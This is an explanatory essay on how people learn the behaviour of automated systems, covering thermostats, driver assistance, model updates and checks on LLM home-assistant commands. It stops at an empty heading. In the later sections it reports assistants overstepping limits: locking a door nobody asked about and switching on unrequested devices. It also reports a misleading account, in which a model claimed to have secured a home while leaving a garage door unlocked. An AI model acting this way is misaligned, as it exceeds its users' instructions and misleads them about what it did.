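The evidence suggests that experience teaches people about what they regularly see and can safely test, but much less about rare failures. A driver who has followed a thousand cars with cruise control on has good reason to trust it behind a car, but has learned nothing about how it responds to motorcycles at the edge of the lane. If the driver extends that trust to the whole system, they will also become more confident about situations they have learned nothing about.

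In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 drivers during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. The car gave a series of warnings when drivers stopped paying attention and eventually locked them out of the system. Drivers learned to respond to these warnings faster, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. They had learned how long they could safely ignore the warnings, which is easy to learn because the warnings come often and do no harm. Learning this did not make them better at watching for the system's mistakes.

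*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* is also consistent with this. Players who won more often had a better idea of the AI's abilities. However, understanding the AI may have helped them win, or they may have learned more about what it could do by winning.

We should therefore expect long-term users of a home assistant to know well how it handles their everyday requests, but to be too confident that it will handle unusual ones correctly. Even if the assistant has switched on the lights correctly for a year, that is little evidence that it will turn the heating down correctly before a holiday.

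### Do training and displays help?

Carney and colleagues also compared the owners in their study with two groups from an earlier study. The group with strong mental models of cruise control had received extensive training, while the group with weak ones had received almost none. After six months of ownership, the owners' test scores were between those of the two groups.

Twenty-seven of the owners also drove in a simulator with a rule-based cruise control that the researchers had programmed to miss certain hazards. The strong group reacted faster than the owners to a slow motorcycle ahead, but the two groups did not clearly differ in their reactions to a work zone or a car drifting towards the shoulder. Across all three groups, drivers with higher test scores reacted faster. This link did not appear among the 27 owners alone, perhaps because there were so few of them.

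This is encouraging for training, but the earlier study formed its groups by screening as well as training, so some of the strong group's advantage may have come from the screening. The Gothenburg drivers made many errors soon after detailed instruction. Staff explained the new valves to the care-home residents in Portsmouth, who kept using them like the old ones. Telling people how a system works may not be enough if they already have a simpler explanation that seems to fit.

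The evidence for better displays is weaker. The Gothenburg drivers used two displays, one redesigned to make the car's mode and the driver's responsibilities clearer. Fifteen of the 25 cases of mode confusion happened with the redesigned display, and wrong or unnecessary actions were split almost evenly between the two. With 16 drivers, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, but there was no sign of a large one. In the Delft survey, owners who were right and sure about their car's features often mentioned clear feedback. The feedback may have helped them, or they may have seen more of it because they used the features more.

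A display can show which mode a car is in because the car's software has that information, but it cannot simply show where a learned controller will fail, because nobody has a complete list of the failures. Driver training has the same problem. An instructor can tell drivers that cruise control may miss a motorcycle because engineers know about this limit. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) explains that developers of a learned system first have to test it to find out what it has learned. They can then give users short descriptions of how it performs on particular groups of cases.

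For a home assistant, such a description might warn that requests naming several devices fail more often than requests naming one. This would help with failures that follow a pattern people can recognise, but not with random ones. The description would also need checking after each update, because a new version may no longer match what users have learned to expect, as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) discusses.

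## Devices that change after people have learned to use them

Drivers who spend six months learning where their cruise control fails can use that knowledge only while the system stays the same. Learned controllers often change after people have got used to them. Some adjust to what people in the household do, and some change when the manufacturer updates them. In both cases, the same request can start to give a different result even though the device looks the same.

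### A thermostat that learned from every adjustment

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the US to use machine learning. It cost $249, when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Its Auto-Schedule feature took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from the temperatures people set, and it kept revising the schedule as they made more adjustments. A second feature, Auto-Away, switched the thermostat to an energy-saving temperature if a motion sensor in the wall unit detected no movement for about two hours.

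For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, and the researchers compared the diaries with screenshots of the thermostat's schedule. Most participants liked the Nest, largely because it was much easier to operate than their old thermostat, but participants disagreed about how well it learned. Nine said that it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these nine kept regular hours or rarely varied the temperature. Eight said the learning did not work well.

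The Nest thermostat's Auto-Schedule recorded the temperatures people set but had no information about why they set them. One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest added the change to his regular schedule. He had been happy with the thermostat in February 2012, but by August he said "I feel like I've lost control over it" and was thinking of removing it.

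Turning the dial on an ordinary thermostat changes only the current setting, but on the Nest it could also change the temperature on later days. Kempton's valve theorists, who turn the dial up high in the mistaken belief that this warms a cold house faster, waste a little heat if they forget to turn it down. With a Nest, they might also be programming the house to overheat at the same time the next day.

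Participants had trouble working out what the Nest had learned. One, who lived with two other people, wondered how it combined everyone's adjustments and whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse it. Another deleted some temporary changes from the schedule, and the Nest then seemed to stop learning. He didn't know why and assumed it was his fault.

Auto-Away was no easier to understand. One participant was working at home when the room warmed to about 80 °F because Auto-Away had switched on. He turned it off, but for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour to make sure it detected him. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out, but he left Auto-Away off because he expected it to fail again. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away wasted energy by failing to switch on when everyone had left.

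A third participant often pressed a button to tell the thermostat that he was at home. When Auto-Away later stopped switching on as often as he wanted, he suspected that he had corrected it too many times. Months later, he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. He had no good way to find out which explanation was right. On the Nest, even testing a theory about Auto-Schedule could change the schedule that the person was trying to understand.

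Some people found ways to work with the learning. One adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun, and the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Others regularly checked the schedule and deleted unwanted entries, or entered the whole schedule by hand.

These participants probably understood the Nest better than most people. Many worked with software, and 18 of the 19 people mainly responsible for the thermostats were men. Other members of their households often used the Nest as they had used their previous thermostat, perhaps without realising that it was learning from them. The study covered only the first version of the Nest, so it can't show how well later versions learn.

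### Remedies for unwanted learning

Yang and Newman proposed three remedies, which they did not test. In one, which they called "exception flagging", the system learns by default from what people do, but people can mark an action as an exception. The man with the visiting daughter could have marked her visit as temporary. The researchers acknowledged that people may not recognise an exception when they make it, and that it is unclear when a device should ask them to label their earlier actions.

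"Incidental intelligibility" means explaining a system in small pieces while people use it for something else. For example, someone who turns down the heating might see a message that the thermostat will do the same tomorrow. Yang and Newman preferred this to a separate explanation, because participants wanted to understand how the thermostat learned only when something had gone wrong.

Their third proposal, "constrained engagement", is to design devices that get some regular attention from people without overwhelming them. They thought the Nest already did this fairly well, since its attractive display and energy records encouraged people to check on it. One participant noticed in these records that his air conditioner ran for at least ten hours a day. Setting the thermostat one degree warmer cut this to six or seven.

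A later system, ThermoCoach, let the household decide whether to adopt each new schedule. It used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to learn when a home was usually empty, then emailed the occupants three alternatives to their current schedule, with estimates of the energy saved and the effect on comfort. They could keep their current schedule or choose an alternative, and could edit a schedule before activating it.

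*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a 12-week trial in which every home had a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, another used its automatic features, and a third, with 13 homes, received schedule suggestions from ThermoCoach. Eight of the 13 adopted a suggested schedule. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the group that used the automatic features.

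This does not show that asking people first saves energy. ThermoCoach also planned its schedules around when homes were empty and aimed to reduce waste, while Auto-Schedule copied people's adjustments, which they often made for comfort. A system that applied ThermoCoach's schedules without asking might have saved as much or more. Asking has a separate advantage for people's mental models, because occupants could see the new schedule before it took effect and knew when it had changed, since they had pressed the button.

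### Measuring what an update breaks

Most manufacturers judge a new version of a model by its overall accuracy, which can rise even as the model starts failing on cases it used to get right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* proposes a compatibility score to measure this. For an old version $h_1$ and a new version $h_2$, the score is

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

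Suppose the old version gets 95 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 98, but the new version's two errors are on cases the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 93 | 2 | 95 |
| Old version wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 98 | 2 | 100 |

The score is 93/95, or about 0.98. A fully compatible update would score 1.

Even an update with a score of 0.98 can cause harm, depending on what people have learned. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

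The old version does best if the doctor knows all five of its failures and always decides those cases correctly herself. She and the model would then get all 100 cases right. After the update, she still overrides the model on the same five cases, although it now gets them right, and she accepts its two new errors. The model's own score has risen from 95 to 98, but their combined score has dropped from 100 to 98.

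Developers can train a new version to avoid such errors. Training normally reduces a quantity called the loss, $L$, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. The paper adds a second term:

$$L_c = L + \lambda D$$

Here $D$ equals $L$ on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others. If $\lambda = 1$, an error on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as any other error. Developers can raise $\lambda$ to put more weight on compatibility.

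The researchers first measured compatibility without the extra term, using models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. They trained each old version on 200 examples and each new version on 5,000. The new versions performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version failed on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. An old version trained on so few examples may have been right partly by luck, so updates to an established product could be more compatible. With the extra term, the researchers could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but performance clearly dropped when they made compatibility high.

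They also tested people's reactions to updates, using the game in which workers decide when to accept recommendations from an AI called Marvin. After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new kinds of error. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly.

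Workers did better after a compatible update. After an incompatible one, their scores dropped and then levelled off. They did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin because they had to relearn which cases Marvin got wrong.

The game's payoffs help explain this result. A worker who always knew when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%, so the update could add at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting one wrong recommendation cost 16 cents, more than the whole benefit. If mistakes had cost little, or if the game had continued for thousands of rounds, the more accurate version might have been better even for workers who had to relearn it. Similarly, a household can probably tolerate an incompatible update to its lamps but not to its front-door lock, because mistakes with a lock are more serious.

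### Updates to language models

Updates to language models also break answers that used to be right. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared versions of several open models after fitting each to the same tasks. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy was almost the same with Llama 1 (72.7%) and Llama 2 (72.9%). But 10.3% of all the questions had gone from right to wrong, giving a compatibility score of about 0.86, and a similar number had gone from wrong to right.

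The researchers reduced these losses by training a small add-on for the new model. At each word or word fragment in the training text, if its current prediction is right, the add-on learns to imitate the new model, and if it is wrong, the old one. In the Llama example, this cut the share of questions that went from right to wrong to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The add-on helped much less when the new model was already far better than the old one. When the old model was very poor at a task, imitating it could lower accuracy.

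Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that consistency has value when both versions are wrong, because people may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. The compatibility score doesn't count such cases. Suppose a voice assistant always turns on the hall light when someone asks for the porch light, so the household has learned to say "outside light" instead. If an update makes "porch light" turn on the garage light, the score doesn't change. But if "outside light" stops working, the household loses its workaround.

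These models are old, but recent ones have the same problem. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade how well passages answered search queries. They kept the instructions the same and set the temperature to zero. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with human graders fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another.

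Yu and colleagues report that the update from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lost 28% of the older model's correct judgments, but their other results show that the loss must have been larger. Overall agreement fell by about 21 percentage points, and losing 28% of the older model's correct judgments would account for only 16 of them. The results would be consistent if 28% were the share of all judgments that went from right to wrong. In that case, GPT-5 mini lost almost half of the judgments that GPT-4o mini had got right. The figure comparable to the 28% was only 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

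The effect also depended on the instructions. When the models graded each passage using a list of questions, GPT-5 mini agreed with the human graders more often than GPT-4o mini did. A home assistant's language model works with a long prompt and many tools, so the maker cannot rely on general test scores to predict what an update will break.

The maker also cannot easily tell which answers have changed for the worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, describe a Qwen model that correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey. They tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence could identify these errors, and found that no signal worked best for every task and update.

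On one multiple-choice test, the new model's low confidence was a good sign that the update had broken an answer only when the researchers limited the comparison to questions the old model had got right. When they compared an answer that the update had broken with one that it had not, the new model was less confident in the broken answer 82% to 85% of the time. A manufacturer usually can't limit the comparison this way, because it doesn't know which of the old model's answers to customers were right. On the full set of questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

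Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This fixed some errors but lost some of the new model's improvements. Of the three updates they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear net gain of 1.8 percentage points, on a small set of programming problems.

Testing an update on recorded requests is simpler. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that operators of industrial controllers fix the model version, record it with every decision, and replay a set of past faults before accepting a new version. A home-assistant company could replay the phrases that households use most, to measure compatibility on the requests people have learned.

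### Whether people notice the change

People can start learning again if they know that a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they phrased requests in much the same way each time. With GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, much like that of people new to chatbots. They had chosen to try a new model, so they had a reason to experiment.

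Some updates change a system's judgments without giving users much reason to suspect it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to five chatbots over several weeks. In late September 2026, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its chatbot service. One option in the interface got a new name, and another disappeared the next day. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, and its scores moved much closer to those of the other chatbots. A regular user might have noticed the longer comments without suspecting that the judgments had changed too.

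Providers can also give people more time to adjust. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions of major model releases, recommends keeping established models available during the transition where possible. People can then return to a version they understand if the new one fails at something important.

### Old habits on a changed device

People may keep using a device in the old way even when they know it has changed. A habit that worked on one device can cause errors on another, which psychologists call negative transfer. *Interface changes causing accidents* (Besnard, 2005) explains that experts reuse familiar actions because this saves mental effort, usually with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Reusing an action can cause an accident if a new device responds to it differently.

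Negative transfer differs from having an outdated mental model. A driver may know that a new car's wiper lever works the other way round and still push it the wrong way when it starts to rain. The care-home residents in Portsmouth who kept turning their new radiator valves fully open or fully closed could have had either problem. They may not have understood or believed what staff told them about the valves, or they may have turned the dial out of habit.

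New habits can also interfere with old ones. In *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, Raissi, Dimara and colleagues had people switch between two abstract keyboard layouts. Even small differences in the second layout made people perform worse on the whole of the first one. If voice commands work the same way, people with an old assistant in the kitchen and a new one in the living room may get worse at using both. This is a considerable extrapolation, because keyboard errors come largely from finger movements.

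These difficulties give people a reason to avoid updates. *The cognitive costs of upgrades* lists negative transfer as one reason users dislike new software, but warns that people who don't upgrade may face security risks. A household can't always avoid the difficulties by keeping the old version.

Kim (2024) examined the problem in cars in *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*. ADAS (advanced driver assistance systems) include adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. An over-the-air update installed while the car is parked at home can change how these systems steer or brake, so the owner may first encounter the change on the road.

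In a dissertation, Kim studied whether drivers' first experience of a new system helped them understand it. Drivers who had tried a system that warned of collisions or intervened to prevent them were more confident but did not understand it better. Those who had tried a system that helped control the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident.

A likely reason is that drivers can see a steering or speed-control system working throughout a journey, while a collision system does almost nothing until there is danger. If so, a short test drive would teach drivers a lot about steering and speed control but little about collision systems, and carmakers should not expect a test drive after an update to teach them about emergency functions.

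Kim also found that drivers tended to understand the new system better when it shared features with the old one, and to have more difficulty when the two were inconsistent. This is what negative transfer would predict. It also suggests that carmakers should keep the parts of a system that drivers already know, even when improving the software behind them.

### Tesla's version 12

Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was an unusually large change. Earlier versions used neural networks to interpret camera images, but hand-written code still governed much of the driving. On 24 November 2023, Elon Musk confirmed that Tesla had begun sending version 12 to employees. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, the update reportedly removed more than 300,000 lines of that code, and neural networks took over more of the driving.

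This change made the car's behaviour harder to explain. If an engineer writes a rule for stopping at a junction, the owner's manual can describe it, and the engineer can check whether an update has altered it. To find out when a neural network has learned to stop, the engineer has to test it at many junctions, and repeat the tests after retraining.

The Tesla drivers whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed had used earlier versions of the software. Many had learned its limits road by road, and version 12 could have made some of that knowledge outdated. The driver who tried each new version on the same stretches of road was in effect running a small compatibility test, which could reveal new errors on those roads but not on roads the driver saw no reason to test again.

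US regulators have since investigated several kinds of failure. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving software works in poor visibility, such as fog or glare. It later upgraded this to a more detailed engineering analysis, citing nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to TechCrunch's *Feds intensify investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software*, the software had failed to detect conditions that impaired the cameras or to warn drivers when their performance deteriorated.

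Tesla had started developing an update to fix this in June 2024, before the investigation began. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in March 2026, Tesla had still not told the agency whether it had released the fix or which cars had received it, TechCrunch reported. Owners would therefore have had no official record to consult. Two people with the same model of car could have had different warning systems and drawn different conclusions about when it was safe to rely on them. NHTSA will also examine what Tesla changed in the detection system and when, according to Teslarati.

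In a separate investigation into traffic violations, NHTSA (2025) wrote to Tesla to ask about the software's ability to detect and respond to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. According to a Xinhua report from October 2025, reposted in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that had injured 23 people. Tesla had updated the software in the same week, so the investigators were studying a product that was still changing. Electrek reported that NHTSA was also looking into how Tesla reports crashes.

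The crash records can be hard to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that federal filings listed Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot as on during three more fatal US crashes. They questioned how much the public could learn from the records, which are partly blacked out.

None of this shows that version 12 made Tesla's cars harder to predict. The visibility investigation covers the software under both its earlier name, Full Self-Driving Beta, and its later one, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so its nine crashes can't all be attributed to the new version. The crash counts also don't show how often the software drove safely or what drivers expected it to do. To measure the effect on mental models, researchers would have to ask the same drivers to predict the car's behaviour before and after an update.

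Overall safety figures, even accurate ones, also cannot show a driver whether the latest version has become worse at a particular junction. In a June 2026 letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused Tesla of promoting the software with misleading statistics and warned that such claims could affect how drivers use it.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

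Doctors can have the same problem with software that helps them make diagnoses. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same information for two similar patients, one before a software update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may not be better. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when even an expert cannot tell why an update changed the software's answer.

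The same problem can occur between hospitals if each retrains its copy of a model on its own patients. A doctor who works at two of them could then get different diagnoses from what appears to be the same product. Learning thermostats can also diverge this way, since each fits its schedule to a different household.

Hatherley considers one remedy, an "update card" that tells users how a new version's performance, limits and error boundary have changed. Google's dated notes on Gemini for Home are a simple consumer version. Hatherley doubts that update cards would be enough. A developer that updates a model every other day could hardly maintain them, busy doctors might find them a burden, and a general description may not help with a particular patient.

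In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also control changes before they reach users. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a significant change to an authorised medical device, which is slow for software that needs regular retraining. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer instead submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new review.

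In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that describes the intended changes, including whether every device will get the same update or some will adapt to a particular hospital or patient. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, release the update and inform users. It should include an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and explain how the manufacturer will control the risks.

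The FDA can review how a manufacturer plans to test and release an update before anyone uses it. This gives the agency much more information in advance than NHTSA had in the Tesla case, when it was still trying to find out whether a fix had reached any cars.

A plan still protects users' mental models only if its tests can detect new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the device. If it required only that overall accuracy not fall, the hospital model in the earlier example would pass, because its accuracy rose from 95% to 98%. The new errors on elderly patients would go unnoticed unless the plan also required separate results for those patients or a minimum compatibility score. That minimum could not be 1, because the manufacturer would then have to reject a version that corrects five old errors but makes two new ones. A more practical plan might allow the update if the manufacturer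 tells doctors to resume checking the model's predictions for elderly patients.

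## Keeping device behaviour predictable

A warning after an update helps people relearn a device. A manufacturer can also reduce how much they have to relearn by limiting what the language model decides and what its commands can do. Methods for doing this act at different points between the user's request and the device, so one product can combine several.

### A fixed path for routine commands

The most direct method is to send the language model only the requests that need it. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* describes a setup in which its template-based assistant, Assist, gets every command first by default. Only requests that Assist can't match go to a language model, if the household has set one up. Assist can handle "Turn on the kitchen light", while a remark that the kitchen is dark could go to the model. This also makes responses to simple commands faster.

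Google announced a similar split for Gemini for Home. Anish Kattukaran, chief product officer of Google Home and Nest, said that simple commands have to "work 10 out of 10 times". According to Gizmodo's *Voice Assistants Are Begging for a Do-Over*, a pared-down version of Gemini handles lights, timers and music, and a more advanced model handles longer conversations. The pared-down version still seems to be a learned model, so its handling of simple commands is not fixed as Assist's is. Gemini for Home still played the wrong songs and misdirected light commands in 2026, so it did not meet Kattukaran's standard.

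Some evidence suggests that the reasoning that helps with vague requests makes simple ones less reliable. *AdaHome* compared several home assistants running on the same small language model. One, Harmony, reasons about every request. It did best on vague requests such as "I want to relax", with 92.2% success, and worst on direct commands, with 41.1%. In 37.8% of the direct commands, it switched on something nobody had asked for. AdaHome gives direct commands a short prompt with no reasoning step, and it succeeded on 86.7% of them.

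The test had only 30 direct commands. Its result supports treating simple commands separately, but it doesn't show how well hand-written rules would do, because AdaHome's short prompt still goes to a language model.

Explicit wording makes a large difference even without a separate path. *Trail* tested a small model on the same kinds of home commands, phrased in four styles.

| Style of request | Correct |
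|---|---|
| Names the room, device and setting in standard wording | 99.4% |
| Gives the same details in everyday speech | 88.5% |
| Leaves the device for the model to work out | 81.7% |
| States only a goal, such as less light | 70.3% |

The 99.4% is probably inflated, because the training and test commands shared homes and sentence patterns. But the decline suggests that a household can get more predictable results by giving explicit commands, much as it had to with a template-based assistant.

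A fixed path requires the developer to write and maintain its sentences in every language. It also doesn't make the device's behaviour more predictable for requests that it passes on to the learned model.

### Reusing commands that worked

Requests that do reach the language model often resemble earlier ones, so IoTGPT, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, reuses commands the model has already written. Given "make the bedroom ready for sleep", the model splits the request into smaller tasks, such as cooling the room and dimming a lamp, and writes the device commands for each. IoTGPT stores these commands with blanks for values such as the temperature. When a similar task comes up, it fills in the blanks for the new situation.

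The researchers tested IoTGPT on 97 tasks in a simulated home with 26 devices, using four language models. They first ran the tasks with an empty memory, then reworded them and ran them again with a full memory. With an empty memory, IoTGPT completed up to 83.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. A full memory raised the success rate by as much as 18.3%. With GPT-4o, it also cut the response time by 34% and the cost by 25%. A version without memory did slightly worse on the reworded tasks, so easier wording can't explain the gain.

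This was close to a best case, because every task in the second round had a counterpart in the memory. The researchers measured how many tasks succeeded but did not measure whether the same request produced the same commands each time. Reuse should make the commands more consistent, since the model no longer writes them from scratch. If a stored command is wrong, the error will repeat until someone corrects it, which IoTGPT lets users do.

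Reuse does not prevent the system from doing more than the user requested. With an empty memory, 8% to 22% of tasks produced commands that were not in the reference answer. Asked to save energy when nobody was home, IoTGPT switched off appliances and also locked a door. The researchers regard many such extras as potentially useful, and some users might agree, but the locked door would probably be unwelcome to someone who had gone out without a key.

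IoTGPT normally shows the user its plan before carrying it out, so the user could remove the door lock from the plan. The researchers switched off this review for the accuracy test. They acknowledge that having to catch unsafe commands burdens users, and suggest building in automatic limits.

### Checking every command against fixed rules

Hewitt (2026), in the thesis *Speaking to the Edge*, built such limits into a voice assistant that runs on a computer in the home. An ordinary program, which Hewitt calls a gatekeeper, checks every command from the language model before it reaches a device. The gatekeeper has a list of the home's devices, their settings and the values each setting accepts. It blocks anything not on the list, and can block one part of a command while letting the rest through.

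Hewitt played 390 recorded commands to the assistant through a laptop's speakers. With the larger of two language models, the gatekeeper intervened in 35 cases:

| Problem with the model's command | Cases |
|---|---|
| Chose an option that the device does not have | 16 |
| Invented a setting | 12 |
| Chose a number outside the permitted range | 5 |
| Invented a device | 2 |

One blocked command would have set the air conditioner to 95, when its range was 14 to 35. Another would have recorded a window as locked, although the window could only open and close. The second command could not have affected the window, but it would have made the assistant's record of the home wrong from then on.

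Even with the gatekeeper, only 82% of the commands had the right result. About 70 failed, twice as many as the gatekeeper stopped. In some of these failures, the system misheard the speech or did nothing, and checking the model's output cannot fix either problem.

Like Jin and colleagues' fixed rules, the gatekeeper lets through valid commands that don't match the request. In an earlier test on written commands, according to the model's reply, it had "enabled security measures to guard the home", but its command locked the front door and set the garage door to "unlocked", a valid setting for a lock.

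The gatekeeper guarantees that commands obey the rules somebody wrote, which is weaker than the guarantee against unsafe commands that Hewitt describes. The thesis's example rules let the heating accept any temperature up to 35 °C, so the gatekeeper would allow a bedroom to stay at 35 °C all night.

Somebody also has to write these rules for each home and update them when devices are added or removed. Strict rules also reject near misses, such as "locked" for a window when the closest permitted word is "closed". Hewitt suggests correcting small errors automatically, for example by changing a number to the nearest permitted value. Such corrections could make surprises worse. The air conditioner would have been set to 35, its hottest setting, whereas blocking the command left the room as it was.

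Trail reduces the manual work by reading the available devices and operations from the home's records. The model then chooses a room, a device in that room and an operation from these lists, so it can't invent any of them. On tests that changed the home or the way the software described it, Trail got 85.3% right, compared with 69.8% for a similar model that wrote commands freely. But Trail can still choose a valid command that would surprise the user. When someone in a room at 21 °C asked for it to be "a bit warmer", Trail chose 26 °C instead of the expected 22 °C.

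### Interlocks that test the result

A stronger check looks at the state that a command would produce. Let $s$ be the current state of the home or car, $a$ a command, $f(s,a)$ the state that follows, and $F$ the set of states that the designer has forbidden. The interlock allows the command only if

$$f(s,a) \notin F$$

For a car, $F$ could include every state in which the car is moving in the dark with its headlights off. Like the headlight check described earlier, this rule doesn't depend on how the software interprets the person's words. It also stays the same when the manufacturer replaces the language model, which gives people one limit they can safely learn.

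Rules about device states can cover combinations in which each state is harmless on its own. Hewitt suggests blocking any command that switches off the security system while a door is unlocked. The thesis only proposes such rules, so the 35 interventions are not evidence of how well the rules would work.

Checking commands is not always enough, because a device can enter a forbidden state without receiving a command. A driver might switch off the headlights while parked, which the rule allows, and then drive away. The interlock therefore has to monitor the car's state continuously and switch the lights back on. Because the driver did not ask for this, a short message should explain why the lights came on.

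An interlock also needs a trustworthy reading of the device's state, from a source that the language model cannot alter. And it can block something a person urgently needs. A rule against unlocking the front door at night would stop someone from letting in an ambulance crew by voice, so the door needs a handle or key that works despite the rule.

### When to ask before acting

Interlocks suit actions that are almost never right. For many others, the assistant can ask. Suppose it has interpreted a request and is about to act. Let $p$ be the chance that the interpretation is right, $L$ the harm if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of asking. Acting immediately has an expected harm of $(1-p)L$, while asking costs $c$ every time. If the person's answer settles the matter, the assistant should ask when

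$$(1-p) \times L > c$$

Equivalently, the device asks when $p$ is below $1 - c/L$. The table applies this rule to invented figures, with $c$ and $L$ in seconds of the user's time.

| | Turning off a reading lamp | Turning off headlights on a dark road |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right, $p$ | 90% | 99.9% |
| Harm if wrong, $L$ | 10 | 100,000 |
| Cost of asking, $c$ | 4 | 4 |
| Expected harm of acting, $(1-p)L$ | 1 | 100 |
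| What to do | Act | Ask |
| Confidence needed to act without asking | 60% | 99.996% |

A car's assistant should decide whether to ask for confirmation based on the harm its next action could cause, not on the person's wording. If it interprets "turn off the reading lights" as a request about the reading lamp, it can go ahead, but if it interprets the same words as a request about all the lights, it should ask first, because the headlights would go off too. It should ask even when it is much more likely to be right than wrong. In a moving car, an interlock that blocks the action is safer than a question, because a tired driver may say yes without listening.

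#### Why the rule needs accurate confidence

The assistant has to estimate $p$. Suppose its estimate for the headlights is 99.999%, but it is right in only 95% of such cases. It will calculate an expected harm of 1 and act, when the expected harm is really 5,000. Too little confidence causes a milder problem. If the estimate for the lamp is 50% when the true probability is 90%, the assistant will ask an unnecessary question.

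Poor calibration therefore does the most damage where mistakes are most serious, and it is also hardest to rule out there. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant is wrong less than 0.004% of the time, testers would need about 75,000 trials without an error.

Current models fall well short of this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that calibrated confidence is hard to obtain when models use tools. An agent may be overconfident that it should call a tool but underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse, so a single correction can't fix both.

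*MICE for CATs* (2025) presents a method meant to improve confidence estimates by using a language model's internal layers. The model processes text in successive layers, and the method measures how closely the answer at each layer resembles the final one. A separate program then converts these measurements into a confidence estimate. In simulated tasks with Llama 3 models, the estimates were at least as well calibrated as those from the other methods tested, and they led to better decisions about when to call a tool. The method could help an assistant decide when to ask about lamps, but the results don't show that it can distinguish 99.9% confidence from 99.996%.

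#### One threshold for every device

Many systems use a single confidence threshold instead of weighing the harm. *Scriptorium* (2026) is a library search program with several AI agents that do different jobs. When its confidence is below 0.7, it asks the user which agent to use. Under the rule above, this threshold is right only if a question does 30% as much harm as a mistake, which is reasonable for a library search.

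Trail refuses to act when its confidence is below 0.27, and it uses this threshold for every device. If the rule for when to ask a question also applies to refusals, the threshold makes sense only if refusing is 73% as bad as a wrong action. That may be true of a lamp, where the person has to repeat the request either way, but it can't also be true of a front-door lock.

AdaHome asks for confirmation when it classes a request as ambiguous, such as "I want to relax", but not when a user gives a direct command to unlock a door, even if speech recognition got the command wrong.

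#### Alternatives to a question

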